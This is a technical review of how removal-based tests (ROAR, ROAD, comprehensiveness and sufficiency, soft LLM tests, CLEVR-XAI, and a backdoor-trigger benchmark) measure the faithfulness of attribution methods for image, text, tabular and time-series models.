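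Multiplying the classifier's probability by a familiarity score can correct an unjustifiably high probability, for example when a network confidently classifies noise. But when the most relevant inputs are removed first, it could increase the distortion caused by unfamiliar images. If the probability is 0.6 and the familiarity score is 0.5, the adjusted value is 0.3, so an unfamiliar image lowers the curve further and improves the explanation's result. The familiarity score may also fall because relevant information was lost. Removing a dog makes the image less similar to the pattern for "dog", even if what remains is an ordinary picture of grass.

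### Removing one patch at a time

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) describes an in-domain single-deletion score, which uses networks trained on images with deleted patches. To avoid heavily damaged images, the tester deletes one patch at a time, records the fall in the output, and restores the patch before deleting the next. The score is the correlation between these falls and the patches' attributions.

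This resembles Sensitivity-n with $n = 1$, except that the network has learned to handle the missing patches. The paper presents it as a solution to unfamiliar inputs, leakage, and the difficulty of comparing different models.

In its ranking of 23 attribution methods, networks designed to be explainable did much better than standard ones. Integrated gradients could beat Grad-CAM and its relatives, as well as methods that cover parts of the image. The sign of the attributions also mattered more than researchers had assumed. For example, if deleting each of four patches lowers the output by 5, 3, 1 and −4 (a rise of 4), correct attributions have a correlation of 1 with the falls. Taking absolute values changes the last attribution from −4 to 4 and reduces the correlation to 0.14.

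Deleting single patches can't reveal redundant evidence, as the maximum model shows. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage if it uses the same network, patches and replacement, because its attributions are then exactly the falls in confidence that the test measures. For other methods, the score measures how closely they agree with occlusion on a network trained to handle deleted patches. This is a reasonable standard for judging the effect of losing one patch, but not for finding which patches together support the decision.

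### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ most in which network they test.

| Remedy | Network tested | Can the mask reveal the class? | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New networks trained on the altered images | Yes, because they can learn the shapes | One network per method, removal level and repeat |
| ROAD | The original | Less easily, because the fill hides the mask | None |
| Training with random gaps | The new network, which can also replace the original | Unlikely, because the training gaps are random | One network |
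| F-Fidelity | An adapted copy of the original | Unlikely, for the same reason | One round of further training |
| Single-deletion score | A network trained with deleted patches | Unlikely, if the deletions are unrelated to the class | One network |

ROAD is the most practical choice for evaluating explanations of an existing image classifier, because it keeps that classifier and needs little computation. If the developer can still choose how to train the network, it is better to include random gaps in the training images from the beginning and use the resulting network for the task. ROAR is better for studying where a dataset contains information about the class.

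The ranking of integrated gradients has varied between tests, so older rankings are no longer a sound basis for choosing a method. Integrated gradients did worse than random under ROAR in 2018. With the most relevant inputs removed first, its SmoothGrad version moved from last to first among four variants in the 2022 experiments with ROAD's fill. Under the single-deletion score in 2024, integrated gradients could beat methods that had done well under ROAR, such as Grad-CAM. The networks and datasets also differed, so these results don't show which test is right.

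Whatever the remedy, the random-order control should remove areas shaped like those the explanation removes. One way to do this is to apply each image's heatmap to a different image, so that the holes keep their size and arrangement but have no particular connection to the new image. If the correct heatmap lowers the output no more than the borrowed one, its apparent success may be due to the shape of the holes. Photographs often have their subject in the middle, so a borrowed heatmap may still cover the object. Shifting it to a random position makes this less likely.

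## Testing explanations of text, tables and time series

The selectivity test needs a ranking of features and a way to remove them. Moving from images to text, tables or time series mainly affects the removal step. Covering a patch of a photograph preserves its size and layout, but removing features from other data can make a sentence ungrammatical, make a table row inconsistent, or leave a gap in a signal that looks like an event.

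### Removing words

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by an embedding, a list of numbers. Some attribution methods score every number in the embedding, so the tester has to combine these scores into one per word. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, added up the LRP scores. For gradient saliency, they took the squared length of the gradient, which discards the signs.

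They removed a word by setting its whole embedding to zero. Their classifier sorted newsgroup messages into 20 topics with 80% accuracy, and they ran the test on 4,963 messages of at least 100 tokens. For messages the classifier got right, accuracy fell fastest when they removed words in LRP's order, more slowly in the gradient's order and slowest in random order.

For messages that the classifier got wrong, the researchers scored each word's relevance to the true class and removed the lowest-scored words first. If the explanation is good, removing these words should lead the classifier to the right answer. LRP worked best because its lowest scores mark evidence against the class. Removing the gradient's lowest-scored words had less effect than removing random words, because a squared gradient near zero marks a word that hardly matters.

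*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) adds a version of the test for misclassified documents, which explains the wrong class the classifier chose and removes the highest-scored words first. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) applies the zeroing test to 1,849 sentences, removing up to five words from each. In one of that paper's two experiments, removing words in order of gradient saliency did worse than removing them in random order.

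Testers can also delete the token, put a mask token in its place, or block the model's attention to it.

| Removal | Grammar | Positions of the other words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the embedding | Leaves a gap | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Delete the token | Joins the neighbouring words | Later words move forward | Shorter |
| Insert a mask token | Leaves a marked gap | Unchanged | Unchanged |
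| Block attention | Leaves a gap | Unchanged | Unchanged, but the model reads fewer tokens |

Deleting a word can create a phrase that the text never contained. Removing "very" from "not very good", for example, produces "not good". The classifier that Arras and colleagues used processes words in adjacent pairs, so deletion would have given it a new pair. Setting the word's vector to zero keeps "not" and "good" in separate pairs.

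A zeroed word still occupies a position. In a transformer, the other words can attend to that position, and after the first layer it can contain information from them. Blocking attention to the position prevents this, much as dropping patches does in a vision transformer. The model then divides its attention among the remaining words.

Mask tokens suit models such as BERT, which learn to fill in masked words before they learn to classify. Many models that generate text have no mask token, and adding one would again give the model unfamiliar input.

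### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for text. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $r$ be the rationale, which is the set of words that an explanation selects from the text $x$, and let $m(x)_j$ be the probability of the class $j$ that the model predicts for the full text. Then

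$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in classifier confidence after deleting the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything except the rationale, so lower is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness corresponds to a single point on the most-relevant-first removal curve, and sufficiency to a single point on the least-relevant-first curve.

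Suppose a model gives "The film was not bad" a probability of 0.80 of being positive. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Rationale | Without it | On its own | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | The film was bad: 0.05 | not: 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| bad | The film was not: 0.35 | bad: 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| not, bad | The film was: 0.50 | not bad: 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

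In "The film was not bad", the phrase "not bad" best explains a positive prediction, but it has the lowest comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when the words are removed. Deleting only "not" produces a larger fall because it reverses the sentence's meaning. The full phrase scores best on sufficiency, which measures how well the words support the prediction on their own, so a tester needs both scores. Replacing "not" with a blank instead of deleting it might not help, since "The film was [blank] bad" also sounds negative.

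When an explanation scores every word, the tester has to decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues propose using the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. Alternatively, the tester can remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the falls in confidence. They call this average AOPC, after the score used for images. Their formula divides the sum by six because it includes a step with nothing removed, so falls of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.25 instead of the 0.30 that dividing by five would give.

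Removing 1% or 5% of the tokens doesn't work well for short texts. Texts in e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, average 16 tokens, so both percentages come to less than one token, and the result depends on how the software rounds.

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME with random scores. The table gives AOPC results for film reviews, FEVER (claims to check against sources) and e-SNLI.

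| Scores | Reviews comp. | Reviews suff. | FEVER comp. | FEVER suff. | e-SNLI comp. | e-SNLI suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best throughout, though this may be partly because it works by altering the text, as the test does. Attention was barely distinguishable from random on FEVER, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency was worse than random.

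Attention did agree better with people. On reports of clinical trials, its agreement with the human rationales was 0.506 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.016 or less for the other methods. But deleting the words it ranked highest barely changed the model's confidence, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002. The classifier for that dataset was weak, which left little for any method to explain, but this is still a clear example of an explanation that looks right to people and fails the removal test.

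### Language models at equal retained information

Some newer tests remove words at random, with probabilities set by the attribution scores, instead of removing the same share of words for every explanation. Zhao and Shan proposed a soft test of this kind in 2024 to avoid the abrupt damage of removing every top-ranked word. In the sufficiency version, the tester keeps word $i$ with probability $s_i$, its score on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise zeroes its embedding. In the comprehensiveness version, the tester removes word $i$ with probability $s_i$.

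Both versions measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance after zeroing every embedding. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

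Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. The distance does not distinguish a rise in probability from a fall. If there are only two possible answers and the probability of "Positive" rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the distance is 0.16. Removing a word that counted against the answer therefore also raises Soft-NC.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan show that the soft test favours explanations with high average scores. The expected number of retained words is the sum of the scores, so an explanation that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text. They measured this using film reviews and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Value Zeroing scores a word by the effect of zeroing its internal representation, and Grad-ELLM,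 their own method, combines attention with gradients.

| | Value Zeroing | Attention | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Grad-ELLM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words retained | 8 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 62 | 80 |
| Soft-NS | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM because they kept the most words.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all the scores of an explanation to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average matches a target $\pi$:

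$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one explanation gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The original test would keep 1.3 words on average for the first and 2.0 for the second. With a target of 0.5, the first needs $\alpha = 0.5$. This takes the square root of each score and makes the two explanations identical. The correction preserves the ranking, but it can't reach every target if an explanation contains many exact zeros, because zero raised to a positive power is still zero.

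They vary $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, average over 15 random removals at each value and report the area under the curve. Each of the two corrected scores, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, therefore needs 285 altered copies of each input.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with five datasets: two of film reviews, one of yes-or-no questions and two of open-ended writing. They tested Grad-ELLM, random scores, attention, gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Value Zeroing and ReAGent, which uses a second language model to suggest replacement words.

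Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models, 0.919 and 0.520, followed by DeepLIFT with 0.887 and 0.517. Its larger lead, on the first model, comes from the yes-or-no questions, where scores exceeded 2 because removing part of the input changed the output more than zeroing all of it did. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 on that model, slightly behind Value Zeroing and attention at 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose how many of the network's layers Grad-ELLM uses by comparing these same scores, so its lead is weak evidence that it is the better method.

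They repeated the test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The table also includes a ranking-based test on the 8-billion-parameter version, in which they removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the prediction differed from the original.

| Method | π-Soft-NC, 70B (higher is better) | π-Soft-NS, 70B (higher is better) | Flips in deletion, 8B (higher is better) | Flips in insertion, 8B (lower is better) |
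|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.420 | 0.593 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| Attention | 0.416 | 0.619 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.385 | 0.603 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.378 | 0.593 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Gradient times input | 0.372 | 0.595 | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.370 | 0.590 | 0.265 | 0.142 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.366 | 0.601 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Random | 0.377 | 0.510 | 0.231 | 0.213 |

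Three established methods scored below random on π-Soft-NC, although every method in the table beat random in the ranking-based test. On the smaller models, the methods mostly beat random on the soft scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need much of the surrounding text to do the task at all, or that the methods may rank the top words badly.

They count flips instead of changes in probability because they consider flips more robust. They also argue that a test based on probabilities would favour Value Zeroing, which directly measures the effect of zeroing a word. The flip test only partly avoids this bias, because Value Zeroing still came first in deletion on Llama and second on Mistral.

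Another variant freezes the attention weights at their values for the intact text, so the output changes mainly because the removed words' content is missing rather than because the model redistributes its attention. No method was clearly best at π-Soft-NC in that setting.

### When the output is a sequence

A language model that classifies a review writes a label such as "Positive", so the test can measure the probabilities at that one word. The prompt also contains instructions, and removing them may cause the model to write something other than a label, so the tester should remove only words from the review. Huang and Chan also had to end Llama's prompt with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because otherwise the model might not answer in the expected format.

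The model generates a longer answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the answer so far, so no single output can serve as the target. Huang and Chan compute their scores at every fifth generated token and average them. At each of these steps, the target is the full set of probabilities for the next token.

For this comparison to measure the effect of the prompt, the answer so far should be the same with the intact and the altered prompt. If the model rewrites its answer after each removal, the tenth token may belong to a different sentence, and comparing the two tenth tokens means little. The tester can instead supply the original answer as a fixed prefix and measure how probable its next token remains. Adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens gives one score for the whole answer:

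$$\log P(y \mid x') = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A fixed prefix can contain the evidence that the tester removed from the prompt. If the answer is "Marie Curie", the model will probably still predict "Curie" after "Marie" even when the question is removed. Choosing the tokens that contain the claim, such as a name or a number, is therefore better than sampling every fifth token.

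For text, the evidence best supports removing equal numbers of top-ranked words, at several percentages and in both directions, with a random-order control. This keeps the amount of retained information equal without a correction, and it separated the methods from random more reliably than π-Soft-NC did. None of these experiments compares the four ways of removing a word, so that choice has to depend on the model. Zeroing has the most support for classifiers with fixed word embeddings. For transformers, the tester should use a removal method that keeps positions unchanged and check the result with a second method.

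### Columns in a table

In a table, each feature is usually a column, such as age or income, and the model classifies one row at a time. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues adapted the Selectivity class in Quantus for tables in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). Because the class accepts only images, they reshaped each row into an image with one pixel per column, then replaced the pixels one by one.

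They used 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and two ensembles of decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost). They explained the predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which applies occlusion to columns by replacing a value with its column's mean. Where possible, they took five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and five that all three got wrong.

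Selectivity hardly distinguished the explanation methods. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models into ten bands by predictive performance. On correctly classified rows, feature ablation had the lowest (best) average selectivity in nine bands, but its lead was never more than 0.011. Most averages were between 0.44 and 0.64, whether or not the models had classified the rows correctly.

The methods differed widely on another metric, Faithfulness Estimate, which compares the attribution scores with the effects of altering features. Feature ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 across the bands, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28. Pereira and colleagues think feature ablation scored highly because it resembles the metric, and they consider Selectivity a fairer way to compare it with the other two methods. This is plausible, but they ran no random-order control, so similar Selectivity scores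 could mean that all three methods are good or that none is much better than chance.

In the best-performing band, Selectivity fell to about 0.3. Pereira and colleagues take this to mean that removing features changed the output less, but by their definition a lower score means that the output falls faster. Scores from different models are not comparable in any case, especially when the number of classes varies from two to eight.

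Replacing a value in one of several correlated columns can also produce an impossible row, like the loan applicant with taxes but no income. Suppose the floor area and number of rooms of houses are standardised and jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, and both are 2 for a large house. Replacing the floor area with the mean gives the row (0, 2), a house of average size with very many rooms. Among houses with that many rooms, the expected floor area is 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so a value of 0 is about six standard deviations away. The combination almost never occurs, even though each value is ordinary by itself. A decision tree still returns an answer for it, though few or no training rows determined that answer.

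Categorical features cause a similar problem. Software often turns a column such as colour into several columns, one per colour, with a 1 in the correct column and 0 in the rest. Setting the 1 to 0 produces an object with no colour, and replacing it with the column's mean can produce a value such as 0.3, which no real object has. The tester should treat all the columns for one category as a single feature.

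Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object to explanations that mix values from different rows, because the mixed rows are not samples from the classifier's training data. They make this objection to common implementations of SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Their method, DFAX, uses only real rows. It scores a feature by how common its value is among rows that the classifier puts in the same class as the row being explained, compared with the other rows.

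Li and Ting evaluated DFAX with deletion and insertion on ten datasets of tables, text and images, replacing removed values with random draws from a standard normal distribution. DFAX had the best averages, 0.324 for deletion (lower is better) and 0.771 for insertion (higher is better), compared with 0.571 and 0.584 for random scores. SHAP and MAPLE, which fits a simple model to similar rows, beat random scores in deletion but not in insertion, where SHAP averaged 0.546 and MAPLE 0.580. Li and Ting tuned every method on the same two scores, so the results don't show how the methods would do on a different test.

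The random draws also create rows that break the correlations between columns. Li and Ting reply that their objection is to how people build explanations, and that the test alters rows only after the explanation is built. But the classifier's output for an impossible row is no more reliable in a test than in an explanation.

As in the loan example, removing strongly correlated columns together reduces the problem. The tester can copy all their replacements from one randomly chosen real row, so the large house would get its new floor area and number of rooms from a single other house. Those values would be consistent with each other, though they may still conflict with the remaining columns, such as the price. However, the tester can no longer tell which column in the group mattered.

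For tables, the experiments best support removing one original variable at a time, measuring both deletion and insertion, and including a random-order control. SHAP and MAPLE failed this control in the insertion test. Removing correlated columns as a group is also sensible, but the argument for it is based on how the data behave, not on a comparison of test results.

### Windows in a time series

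A time series is a list of measurements in order, and neighbouring measurements usually contain much the same information. Removing one therefore takes away very little, and the value that replaces it can look like an event. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) studies a network that recognises 15 kinds of disturbance in the voltage of a power grid, including notches and spikes. Setting one measurement near the peak of a smooth wave to zero would create a narrow notch.

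The voltage repeats 50 times a second, and each signal contains ten cycles of 64 measurements. Chen and colleagues remove 64 measurements at a time because this is the shortest window that removes a full period of a repeating disturbance, such as flicker. A shorter window removes only part of a cycle, so the network's response also depends on which part is missing.

One study compared explanation windows of different widths by measuring how well the explanations overlapped with the true disturbances. In one version, the overlap rose from 0.632 with quarter-cycle windows to 0.716 with one-cycle windows, and was 0.712 with two-cycle windows. This supports using one-cycle windows to locate disturbances, but it doesn't show how window width affects deletion scores.

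The deletion and insertion tests used 300 signals, 20 for each disturbance. Each step removed or restored one window's worth of measurements, with zeros replacing the removed values. The proposed explanations are occlusion maps computed for 100 slightly different versions of the trained network, then averaged or summarised by percentiles.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
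|---|---|---|
| Averaged occlusion | 0.263 | 0.461 |
| Occlusion | 0.294 | 0.450 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.451 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.338 | 0.457 |

Averaging the maps gave the best deletion and insertion scores, but it took 7,400 passes through the network per signal, while LIME and KernelSHAP each used 128 altered signals. Ordinary occlusion and LIME were nearly tied. Chen and colleagues conclude that occlusion-based methods are the most faithful, partly because they did much better on a third measure, the correlation between each window's score and the fall in probability when only that window is removed. Occlusion scores are almost exactly those falls, so this measure favours occlusion. The deletion and insertion results come from one set of signals with no random-order control, so small differences may not be meaningful.

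Replacing values with zero fails for interruptions, which are disturbances in which the voltage stays close to zero for a stretch. Zeroing that stretch changes almost nothing, so a correct explanation scores poorly. In other signals, a zeroed cycle may look like a short interruption. Replacing values with noise would also work poorly for this network. Adding noise with a thousandth of the signal's power lowered its accuracy from 98% to 50%, because it was trained on signals without noise.

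The undisturbed wave might be a better replacement. Chen and colleagues already use it to mark where each disturbance begins and ends, but they did not try it in the deletion test. It would remove an interruption by restoring the normal voltage and would leave no gap in other signals.

This study best supports removing adjacent measurements in windows of one natural period, and replacing them with zero only where zero doesn't itself indicate a class. Spikes and notches are much shorter than one period, so windows of that length can't show whether an explanation has located them exactly. Tests on these features should also include a run with shorter windows, and compare each explanation with windows of the same length at random positions.

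## How the scores compare with known answers and with each other

Nobody knows the correct heatmaps for a network trained on ordinary photographs, so researchers can't check a removal score against them. They can still test whether the score is consistent and build artificial tasks in which they know where the evidence is.

### Agreement across images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used a small network trained on CIFAR-10 to test consistency. They explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images with gradient saliency, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. They also included an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels and computed AOPC in both orders. A third metric, which they call faithfulness, correlates each pixel's score with the fall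 in the output when only that pixel is removed.

To measure consistency, they borrowed Krippendorff's alpha from psychological testing, where it measures agreement between judges. Here each image acts as a judge that ranks the explanation methods:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. When there are many complete rankings without ties, an alpha that accounts for the distance between ranks nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of images.

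| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without it | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
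| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here is 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked low on most images. The real explanation methods were harder to tell apart.

When only two methods are compared and method A beats method B on a share $p$ of a large collection of images, alpha is $(2p-1)^2$. An alpha of 0.65 then means that A wins on about 90% of the images, and 0.48 means about 85%. If A wins on 60%, alpha is only 0.04.

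One method can score higher than another on average, with great statistical certainty, and still score lower on many images. Suppose A's AOPC exceeds B's by 0.05 on average, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.20. Over 10,000 images, the standard error of the average is 0.002, so the lead is not due to chance. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, B scores higher on 40% of the images. The average is useful for choosing one method for a whole collection, but to explain a single decision, it is better to run the test on that input.

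Tomsett and colleagues argue that a valid metric must be reliable. This holds for repeated measurements of the same thing, but scores on different images are not repeated measurements. One method may be better for an image of a frog and another for an image of a truck, in which case even a perfect metric would have a low alpha. A tester who replaces pixels with random colours could separate real variation from noise by repeating the test on the same images with new colours. If the ranking of methods for an image changes between repeats, the test is too noisy for that image.

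A metric can have a high alpha and still rank methods incorrectly. For example, a metric that always ranked methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising alpha by changing how the classifier is trained. But more consistent rankings for the new classifier don't show that the rankings are correct, or that they apply to the old one.

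### Agreement between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues also found that the methods ranked in opposite ways under the two removal orders. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector did best, even though the edge detector's output contains no information about the network. Gradient times input did worst in this order, although it had done best when the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the mean colour. A random-order control would not have revealed that an explanation can score well without any information about the network, so an edge detector is a useful second control.

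Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with the mean colour destroys little information. Second, some methods give negative scores, so their lowest-ranked pixels are evidence against the class. The network's confidence was already above 0.99 on 59% of the images, so removing this evidence could hardly raise it. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, these methods did beat a random order. Using log-odds instead of confidence would leave room for a rise on the other images too, but Tomsett and colleagues did not try this.

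The scores also disagreed within each method. For DeepSHAP, AOPC in most-relevant-first order and AOPC in least-relevant-first order had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high AOPC is good in the first order and bad in the second, so DeepSHAP tended to do badly in one order on the images where it did well in the other. The other methods also had positive correlations, between 0.11 and 0.53.

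A likely cause is that some predictions are fragile. The network's confidence in them falls sharply whichever pixels the tester removes, so AOPC is high in both orders. The symmetric relevance gain reduces this effect by subtracting one curve from the other.

Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and claim only that their results prove the metrics can be unreliable. They recommend that testers repeat the checks on their own data. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopts two of these checks, alpha and the correlation between methods' scores across images. The correlation is harder to interpret, because fragile images can make all methods' scores rise and fall together even if the explanations have nothing in common.

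### Questions about synthetic scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes to create a task with known answers. Each of the 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface, and a network answers questions about them. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a good heatmap should mark the sphere. The question determines which object matters, so a method can't succeed just by marking everything that stands out.

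The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparisons or positions. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues measured two things on those:

- **Mass accuracy** is the share of the heatmap's total relevance that falls on the target object.
- **Rank accuracy** takes as many top-ranked pixels as the target has, and gives the share of them that lie on the target. If the target has 400 pixels and 288 of the top 400 are on it, the result is 0.72.

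The table gives averages for eight of the methods they tested. Large targets have more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
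| Gradient saliency | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a uniform heatmap would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Even Grad-CAM scored higher than that. Its score is low partly because of its coarse resolution. The network's last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering about 330 pixels of the image, while the small objects average 189 pixels. So Grad-CAM can't confine its relevance to a small object even if it picks the right cell.

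Some of the ranking also depends on tuning. Arras and colleagues chose each method's best variant using the same questions and scores they then reported. Integrated gradients ranked second because it used a grey reference image. With a black one, both its accuracies fell to 0.27. LRP has many variants, and Samek helped to introduce it. But LRP also led on the complex questions without further tuning, with a mass accuracy of 0.82 on the strictest definition of the relevant objects, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients.

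Arras and colleagues did not run pixel-flipping on these heatmaps, so their results can't directly show whether it would have ranked the same methods highest. Earlier removal tests allow only a rough comparison because they used other networks and images, and their results are mixed. LRP also beat gradient saliency and deconvolution in the 2015 region perturbation experiments. ROAR gave a conflicting result, ranking integrated gradients and guided backpropagation below a random order. In Zhang and McMillan's experiments, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on deletion, as it does here, but lost to it by a wide margin on insertion.

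### Whether the network uses only the target

The benchmark assumes that the network relies on the target object and little else. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, because only the object shows its colour. The results hardly changed, with LRP's mass accuracy rising from 0.85 to 0.87 and that of integrated gradients falling from 0.71 to 0.70. They take this to confirm that the target objects can serve as the correct answer.

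The network's high accuracy shows that it uses the target, since it could not otherwise know the colour, but it may use other objects as well. To find the tiny cyan sphere, it has to rule out the large cyan sphere and the tiny cyan cube. Integrated gradients put 97% of the relevance on objects, with 71% on the target and 26% on other objects. That 26% could be an error or a correct record of this search, but scoring with the masks counts it as an error in either case.

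Arras and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with shadows. A shadow can reveal an object's shape, but it lies outside the mask, so a heatmap that correctly marked it would lose points.

The masks also fail when the network makes a mistake. In one example, the network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow ball, apparently because it had relied on a brown cylinder. Every heatmap had a mass accuracy of 0.0, although marking the cylinder would explain the mistake. Arras and colleagues therefore excluded wrong answers. Removal tests can include them, because they measure the effect on whatever answer the network gave.

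One could check directly whether the target mask is a fair standard for a question by recolouring or removing the other objects. If the answer's score changes, the mask is too narrow.

### A planted trigger

A backdoor gives researchers more control over what the network uses. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added a trigger pattern to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The network learned to predict that class whenever the trigger was present. A correct explanation of the prediction should mark the trigger.

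The test then works as follows:

1. Add the trigger to a clean image, and explain why the network predicts the chosen class.
2. Select the top-ranked pixels.
3. Replace them with the same pixels from the clean image.
4. Record whether the network still predicts the chosen class, and what share of the trigger's pixels the selection covers.

Yang and colleagues call the first result the attack success rate (lower is better) and the second trigger recall (higher is better). The procedure is itself a removal test, but with an unusually good replacement value, because the clean image shows what the picture looks like without the evidence. With an ordinary photograph, the tester has to guess.

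Tests on three datasets give good evidence that the trigger controls the prediction. On CIFAR-10 with a half-transparent trigger, the backdoored network assigned all the triggered images to the chosen class and classified 92.8% of the clean ones correctly. A network trained without the backdoor classified 94.3% of the clean images correctly and assigned only 0.8% of the triggered ones to the chosen class. The results were similar on ImageNet and on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic sign images.

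Yang and colleagues compared nine methods and found that gradient methods and methods related to integrated gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which both produce coarse maps. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while the methods related to integrated gradients did best on GTSRB and varied less between datasets. They reached this conclusion using both the attack success rate and trigger recall, so in this setting a removal score with a suitable replacement broadly agreed with the known location of the evidence.

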